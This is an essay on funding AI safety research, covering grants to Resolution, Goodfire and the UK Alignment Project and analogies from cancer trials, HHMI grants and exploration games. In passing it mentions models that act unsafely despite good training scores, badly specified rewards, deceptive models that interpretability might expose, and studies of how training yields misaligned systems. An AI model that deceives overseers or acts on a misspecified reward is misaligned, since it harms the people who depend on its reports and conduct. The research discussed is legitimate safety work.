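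The founders argue that theory is easier to check than many experiments. When AI systems can produce hundreds of apparent advances, proofs give researchers a second way to filter out the false ones. They say a proof is worth "a thousand experiments", though this is a slogan and not a measurement. Among other things, they aim to guarantee that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough data and time. They would not prove this for neural networks directly, but under certain assumptions about training, and would then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

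The founders concede that a formal proof of this kind would still leave room for doubt because it would cover a simplified case. They also think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and current AI systems are worse at this than the best human researchers.

So Resolution is an unusual example for the argument about founders. It combines theory with experiments, and its leaders had long records before they asked for money. A mathematician with a new idea and no collaborators would learn little from it about raising a first $142,000.

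### Simplex and Goodfire

Simplex is another organization that began with a theory. Its founders, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, work with computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what a predictor must remember about the past to predict the future. In 2024 they and their colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from a simple hidden process. The theory specifies exactly which fractal an ideal predictor's beliefs should form, and the researchers found that fractal in the network's activations. Like Timaeus, they had turned abstract mathematics into a prediction that an experiment could contradict. In June 2026 Resolution's founders named Simplex and ARC as theory institutions that were also scaling up.

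Goodfire, the interpretability company that Sharkey joined, took a commercial route. It raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, according to *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Lightspeed Venture Partners, Anthropic, B Capital and others joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had advised on the 2016 review of MIRI, praised the field in the announcement.

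Goodfire's investors could assess its team, which included former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, and Ember, a platform that lets customers inspect and change what a model has learned. The Arc Institute, a biology research organization, had already used Goodfire's tools to find biological concepts inside a model trained on DNA. Investors therefore did not need to settle whether interpretability will ever expose a deceptive model. Slow research can attract a great deal of money if it yields something useful along the way, and learning coefficients may one day be useful enough to attract such funding to Timaeus's line of work.

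### How the Alignment Project chose what to fund

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million, according to the UK government's official notice, *The Alignment Project*. Its first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares the sum, about $20 million, with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, and with ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI project.

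OpenAI, Microsoft and several other partners had joined by February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said it wanted to support independent research and conceptual approaches that people could pursue outside the frontier companies.

UK AISI published the problems it wanted applicants to work on. Its *Our priority research areas* organizes them by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, starting with information theory and complexity theory and including economic theory, learning theory and cognitive science. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* also covers tests of models, so theorists and evaluators competed for the same fund. The institute said on the forum LessWrong that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the safety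 community underrated.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, offers unusually clear questions. In one version of AI debate, one system breaks an argument into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. A 2025 analysis put an upper limit on the computing the second system needs. One open problem is to lower that limit or prove that it can't be lowered. A complexity theorist who has never read about AI risk could work on this, and another could check the answer.

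Problems in learning theory are harder to state so neatly. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is about how training leads a model to generalize, which matters because a model can score well in training and still act unsafely when its inputs change or its reward is badly specified. Timaeus built on Edmund Lau's 2023 work on estimating learning coefficients, and Lau also wrote about these problems for the Project. The two examples are therefore less independent than they look, since some of the same people supplied the theory, described the problems worth funding and later worked together.

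Applicants first wrote up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget, and listed up to five relevant earlier outputs. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability (including "clear, tangible outputs") and the team's apparent ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. A separate panel judged the revised plans so that sponsors could not argue for their own projects.

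UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between quick and long-term benefits, but its terms were less neutral. It recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the others. It paid monthly, after researchers had spent the money and reported on agreed milestones, and it could ask for a partial refund if they did not finish and had no valid reason.

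A proof can easily take longer than six months, and a theorist cannot promise one by month three. Theorists could set softer milestones, such as a solved special case or a written explanation of why an approach fails, and the institute accepted papers and simulations as final deliverables. Even so, a cautious theorist would have good reason to propose a problem that already seemed close to solved.

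### What the first round paid for

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The average grant is about £450,000.

The awards announcement does not divide the £27 million between theory and other work, and many projects would be hard to classify. Some are clearly theoretical. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying which rules and incentives should surround an AI system, including when it should forget what it knows. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Ben Van Roy's plan for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system. TSE's *Congratulations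 to Alex Smolin!* (2026) announces a grant to two economists for work on misalignment and trust between people and AI. ARC's work on random networks also received Project funding. At £50,000 to £1 million each, these four grants would total between £200,000 and £4 million.

Other awards combine theory with building or testing. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, and they plan to test it at a meaningful scale. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is working on a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported two awards for making AI more trustworthy and secure.

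In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants that summer. By August, according to the institute's website, a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The institute's alignment team had left in June to found Resolution, which may explain the change, although the website gives no reason. A theorist whose grant ended in late 2026 could not count on another round, however good the results were.

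### What each funder could check

| Recipient | Who decided | Amount | What they could check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, 2023 | Individual donors on Manifund | $142,000 | Murfet's earlier work and a plan to test the main assumptions |
| Goodfire, 2025 | Venture investors | $50 million | The team, a product and early partners |
| 60 Alignment Project awards, 2026 | Expert reviewers and a board | £27 million in all | A link to the stated priorities, a plan with milestones and past publications |
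| Resolution, 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Up to $160 million | The founders' records, including Timaeus's measurements |

Personal trust was probably decisive for Timaeus and Resolution. Hubinger could read a difficult proposal, and other donors could rely on his judgement without reading it themselves. Funding on trust is quick, but it favours theorists who already know someone like Hubinger and, as with MIRI, gives little warning of when to stop.

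Publishing a list of problems is a better way for a funder to handle relevance, the main point of dispute over MIRI, because it settles for everyone, in advance, what counts as relevant. Reviewers then only have to judge whether a proposal could solve the problem, which a complexity theorist or an economist can do without a view on superintelligence. But if the funder chooses badly, dozens of careful researchers will prove things that do not help. The institute did accept proposals outside its list, though applicants had to argue for their relevance.

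Proofs are the strongest check on whether a result is correct. Two of the Project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, argued in statements for the institute that provable guarantees suit AI because attackers, or the training process, will search for any weakness. This is a reason to want proofs, but it does not show that anyone can prove something useful about a frontier model, and Resolution's founders do not expect to.

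Intermediate results helped Timaeus's case most. A donor who could not follow the geometry could still see that the researchers had worried about scale, tested it at 3 million parameters and reached billions a year later. These results were informative because the researchers could have failed in public. They established that the theory describes something real about networks, but whether it will make one safer is still open. Murfet has since announced that the Alignment Journal is starting to invite papers for review, which could one day give small donors an expert opinion even if they don't know an expert.

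### What this does for founders

The Alignment Project funded researchers, but its rules made it an awkward way to start an organization. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes the costs of setting up a new entity, including its website and bank account. It also excludes staff training and emergency reserves. A lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organization. The institute was willing to pair independent researchers with a host, but the host would receive and manage the grant. Companies could get equity investment.

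Monthly payment in arrears is a particular problem for a new group with no reserves. For example, a team that spends £40,000 a month and is paid for each month one month after it ends would spend £80,000 before any money arrived. A university could easily cover that, but a new nonprofit would need another donor first. The institute did consider paying once in advance in exceptional cases.

The rules did not exclude nonprofits, and LawZero and ARC both benefited, but these organizations already existed. At least one new team, however, waited for a grant from the institute before it started hiring.

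Academic grants may take longer to help founders. Timaeus came out of a university mathematics group that had time to develop the idea before anyone built an organization around it. If a few of the Project's economists and learning theorists find that their methods work on AI, they could also start organizations, with early papers to show a donor. That might take several years, so it is too early to know whether the awards made in February 2026 will lead to this.

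So far, the people who ran the Project are the clearest examples of participants who went on to found something. Resolution may make it harder for the next group to do so, because it wants to hire the same experienced researchers that new founding teams need. Its founders acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that they don't plan to recruit people who still need a lot of mentorship. They have set aside a small part of their grant to fund research elsewhere.

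## Cancer trials and long grants: the same pressure measured outside AI

No AI safety funder appears to have compared founders given long grants with similar founders given short ones. The histories of MIRI, ARC, Apollo and Timaeus are too few and too different to show what such a comparison would find. Medicine and biology have thousands of projects, decades of records and outcomes that people mostly agree on, so economists have been able to measure how waiting for results changes what researchers work on.

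### Cancers that take longer to study

To get a cancer drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company usually has to show that the drug helps patients live longer. This takes less time when the patients are very ill, because more of them die during the trial. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two trials of prostate cancer treatments published in 2011. A private company funded a three-year trial for men whose cancer had spread through the body, while the US National Cancer Institute, a public body, funded an 18-year trial for men with early cancer.

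Companies have two reasons to avoid longer trials. One is the patent system. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies nearly always file before they start trials on patients. If a company files just before a three-year trial, it has 17 years left to sell the drug without competition, compared with two years after an 18-year trial. A US law gives some companies back half a year for each year of trials, up to five years, which would turn the two years into seven. The other reason is that managers may care too much about short-term profits. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much each reason contributes, which is unfortunate here because only impatience has an obvious counterpart among AI safety funders.

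They counted the trials open to each group of cancer patients between 1973 and 2011 and compared the counts with how long those patients usually live.

| Patients | Survive five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has come back | Few | 17,679 |
| Cancer that has spread through the body | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer still in one place | About 70% | 6,083 |
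| People at risk of cancer (prevention) | Not applicable | 523 |

They then divided patients more finely, into 201 groups by organ and stage. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average, and the gap grew slightly after adjusting for the number of patients.

Favoring quick trials could be sensible, since patients benefit from them sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public funders with private ones. The same 10-point difference in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. About 120 trials with a known sponsor lasted more than 20 years, and essentially all of them were public. The comparison is limited because about half of the trials had no recorded sponsor, and because public funders often test new uses of drugs that companies have already developed.

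Some evidence from the world's poorest countries points the other way. According to *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, companies there mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, and patients with three of those four often live a long time. But these cancers are also very common, and a company can test a drug on the most advanced cases. Budish and colleagues found much the same pattern when they compared different stages of the same cancer.

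A grant cycle, like a patent's term, runs down while slow work is under way. Public trials are a closer comparison, because the people who run them don't need a patent to make the work worthwhile, and they too did less research on slow cancers. But a drug company earns nothing from a drug until it shows a benefit to patients, or something regulators accept as a sign of one, whereas an AI evaluator can publish a result and renew a grant without showing that the test made anyone safer. The cancer data are good evidence that long waits discourage research, but we cannot use them to estimate how strongly founders respond to the much shorter waits they face.

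### Early indicators: a remedy and a risk

It could also be that early cancers offer scientists fewer promising ideas, much as some people think there are few good theory agendas. Blood cancers provide a way to check this. For leukaemia and lymphoma, the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, which are measures such as blood cell counts that predict survival well and change much sooner. In a sample of drug approvals that Budish and colleagues examined, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53% for other cancers.

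Blood cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and longer survival did not discourage research on them. Among cancers that kill quickly, where an early indicator saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials there too. The record in cancer prevention is consistent with this, since the FDA had approved only six preventive products and four of them relied on early indicators. Makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, had to show that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the cancer, so they did not have to wait decades for cancers to appear. The other two preventive products relied on publicly funded trials.

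Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life patients lost to the delay. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers with similar starting points. If the other cancers had kept pace, their patients' five-year survival rate would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, which is worth about 1.07 years of life per patient, or about 890,000 years across everyone diagnosed in the United States in 2003. The estimate is very rough: at the value of $100,000 per year of life that they used, their 95% confidence interval runs from about 70,000 to 1.7 million years. It also measures the harm from slow trials in general rather than from impatient companies, because faster trials would help patients even if every company were perfectly patient.

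An early indicator can mislead, though. Levels of a protein called PSA rise as prostate cancer grows, but PSA does not cause the growth, so a drug could lower it without helping anyone live longer. Researchers have to check an indicator against survival in many trials before they can trust it, and *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* argues that this uses up some of the time the indicator is supposed to save. It also argues that early indicators have probably led companies to change which patients they test drugs on, giving up some speed for a larger initial market. Budish and colleagues would count some of that change as a gain, since they wanted more research on patients with early cancer.

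Many researchers now use indicators that have not passed this check. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* reports that overall survival is the main measure in only a third of trials, and in only 12% of breast cancer trials. A common substitute is the time until the cancer gets worse, which is often a poor guide to how long patients live. *Cancer medicines* blames the drug industry's control over trial design, and argues that the measures that get a drug to market fastest have prevailed whether or not they are valid.

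Blood cell counts are useful because doctors have compared them with outcomes for thousands of patients. ARC's target of beating random sampling might be an early indicator of progress in theory, but nobody can yet compare it with a record of which powerful AI systems turned out to be safe. Evaluations have the same problem. For example, METR's automatic tests of code did not reliably predict even the results of human review.

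AI safety researchers can still run smaller checks of this sort. They can test whether methods that do well on random networks also do well on trained ones, or whether models with good scores on tests of deception cause fewer incidents when people use them. The history of heart disease research suggests that public funders might have to pay for such checks. The US government supported the Framingham Heart Study for decades. The study identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks, and later trials helped confirm that they were good early indicators. Budish and colleagues point out that no single company had much reason to fund this work, because its competitors would have benefited too. An evaluation or theory group that wants to test its own indicator is in a similar position.

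### Paying for what a funder can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that rewarding a measurable result can do harm even when the measurement is perfectly accurate. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the test leaves out.

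Suppose a researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She doesn't mind how she divides the time between experiments, which she can publish, and thinking about whether they matter, which nobody can measure. A week's work is worth √(E × T), where E is the hours of experiments and T the hours of thinking. Her funder asks for 20 hours of each, she agrees, and the week is worth √(20 × 20), or 20. The funder then offers a bonus for each hour's worth of experiments. She can now earn more without working longer by moving hours from thinking to experiments, so she moves all of them. Even if the bonus gets her to work 50 hours, the week is worth √(50 × 0), or 0.

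The result is so stark because the two tasks compete for her time hour for hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out what happens when they compete less. If the funder can measure experiments exactly, and the researcher would do some thinking without extra pay, the best bonus is

$$\text{bonus}=B_E-B_T\times\frac{C_{ET}}{C_{TT}}$$

B_E and B_T are the values of a little more experimenting and a little more thinking. C_TT is how much harder an extra hour of thinking makes the next one, for instance by tiring her. C_ET is how much harder an extra hour of experiments makes that same hour of thinking. Suppose B_E and B_T are both 10. If experiments add half as much difficulty as thinking does, C_ET/C_TT is ½ and the best bonus is 5. If they add just as much, the best bonus is zero.

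The ratio can also be negative. If experiments give her ideas and make thinking easier, it might be −½, and the best bonus would be 15, which is more than the experiments themselves are worth. Wentworth and his critics disagree roughly about whether the ratio is positive or negative. People who think experiments keep theorists from fooling themselves believe it is negative. If they are right, paying for visible results also produces better theory. For Wentworth's Bob, the ratio is positive.

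Among the grants to AI safety groups, Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI was the closest to a fixed salary, and the Alignment Project's monthly payments against milestones were closer to a bonus. But in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed salary works only for someone who would do a reasonable amount of good work without a bonus. The model assumes the researcher has already been chosen, so it doesn't help a funder decide which of 50 theorists to support. It also deals with how a worker divides a week, whereas a founder chooses a whole organization's subject, often for years.

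Their advice on dividing up jobs fits organizations better. They found that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and offer strong rewards only for the first. ARC and METR ended up with something like this arrangement when the evaluation team left ARC. Apollo kept both kinds of work under one budget until its leaders chose evaluation. But separation helps only if somebody pays the theorists on different terms. A single employer can set different terms for each job, while two independent organizations may have to apply to the same donors and meet the same expectations.

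### Scientists with longer, more forgiving grants

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American research funder, comes close to paying scientists a fixed salary and trusting them to use it well. It chooses people rather than projects. In the 1990s it appointed scientists for five years at a time, treated the first review leniently, and reduced funding over two years for those it did not renew. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of life science research, spends about $30 billion a year, as Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso note in *NIH Peer Review*. Its standard grants last roughly three to five years, pay for a particular project, and end if the scientist fails to renew them.

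*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied on NIH grants. HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its funding. The researchers therefore used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them, then gave more weight to the NIH scientists who most resembled HHMI appointees.

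They also compared each group with its own past. As a made-up example, if HHMI scientists went from two outstanding papers each to five, while similar NIH scientists went from two to three, the estimated effect would be two papers per scientist, because one of the three extra papers would probably have come anyway.

HHMI's scientists published about 39% more papers than this method predicted they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more failures, with about 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues read this as a sign that the scientists were taking bigger risks, and found that they also moved into newer topics. The failures alone are weak evidence of risk-taking, because they grew about as fast as total output. The share of top-1% papers rose by about 40% (1.96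 ÷ 1.39), which is harder to explain by extra output alone.

The weighting can adjust only for what is in a scientist's record. HHMI's reviewers may have recognized promise that publications did not yet show, and some of those scientists would then have outperformed their peers on any grant. HHMI's support also brought extra money and prestige, and prestige alone may attract citations. Even if the whole effect is real, the study cannot separate the effect of the five-year term from the effects of the lenient review, the freedom to change projects or the money.

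For AI safety, this is the best available evidence that patient funding changes what good researchers do, and that the change can be large. It does not measure the selection effect in the invented example of evaluation and theory projects, where the funder's rules changed only which projects survived. HHMI's scientists were already successful, and most had a university behind them. A theorist with a new organization and nine months of funding might respond more strongly to a secure grant, or might lack the judgement that helped HHMI's scientists use their freedom well.

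HHMI also had evidence about whom to trust, because by the time it appointed biologists, others in the field had read their papers, repeated some of their experiments and built on the results. Coefficient Giving's commitment to Resolution is similar in that it backs an established record, which a new theorist doesn't have. Five years may also be too short to judge a theorist, though it is reasonable for judging a biologist.

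### Looking where someone has already looked

Founders might cluster around evaluations even without pressure from funders. Manso and three other economists studied why people keep working on a moderately good option when a better one may be hidden nearby. They call this the streetlight effect and tested it with a game in which players had no grants to renew.

For *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024), Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues recruited 180 people to play an online game in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, and each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond. In one version these gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. The players took turns choosing a mountain, saw which gems the group had found, and then chose again. Players who picked the same mountain each got the full value of its gem.

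In some rounds, the researchers revealed what one mountain contained before play began. When it was a topaz, the information made no significant difference. When it was a diamond, everyone could go straight to it and the group did much better. But when it was a ruby, the group earned about 5% less than groups that started with no information. It explored far fewer of the other mountains, and in rounds where one of the mountains held a diamond, its chance of finding it was 56% lower.

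Learning where a ruby was left the group worse off, even though the fact was true and useful. An unknown mountain is worth 4 on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11), so a player who explores one instead of taking the known ruby gives up 2 in the first turn. The explorer has a one-in-five chance of finding a diamond, which is worth an extra 5 in the second turn, for an expected gain of 1. Each player therefore does better by taking the ruby. But all five players can use a diamond once someone finds it, so the group's expected gain is 5, against a loss of 2. If all the players act in their own interest, they take the ruby twice and earn 60 between them. With no information, they would each try a different mountain and could expect about 65.

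Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for the same pattern in research on the genes behind several thousand diseases. By 1982, scientists had found a moderately promising gene for Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, and they kept studying it. In 1999, they found the gene that actually causes the disease. Early research on Gardner syndrome, a bowel disorder, produced only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found its cause in 1991.

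Diseases with a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, depending on the estimate, and their breakthroughs came about two to three years later. Scientists might have found only moderate leads for some diseases because there was nothing better to find. To allow for this, the researchers looked at genes that humans share with mice, which biologists tend to study first because they are cheaper to study. Whether these genes turn out to be moderately promising is largely luck, and breakthroughs were still rarer for diseases where more of them did.

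An evaluation group could be the ruby in this game. A new founder can see that METR and Apollo found money, staff and an audience, while most theory agendas are like the unexplored mountains. If a theorist finds a way to align powerful AI, everyone benefits, including people who spent those years on evaluations, so each founder has a reason to leave the search to others. Better-informed funders or longer grants would not remove that reason, but a funder could pay people specifically to explore.

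Competition weakened the effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, knowing about the ruby no longer lowered the group's earnings, though players still explored less. When only one could profit, knowing about the ruby made no significant difference. In the genetic research, the effect also disappeared for diseases that many scientists were studying. If evaluation groups start to compete hard for the same donors and the same access to models, some founders would probably look elsewhere. Growth in funding has the opposite effect, since it leaves room for more founders in evaluation work.

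The game assumes that players know what each gem is worth, but people in AI safety disagree about whether evaluations are a ruby or a diamond. If they are the diamond, founders are right to crowd around them. The players also learned for certain what was inside a mountain as soon as one of them explored it, but MIRI's theorists worked for years and outsiders still could not agree on what they had found. Their work therefore gave the next founder little guidance.
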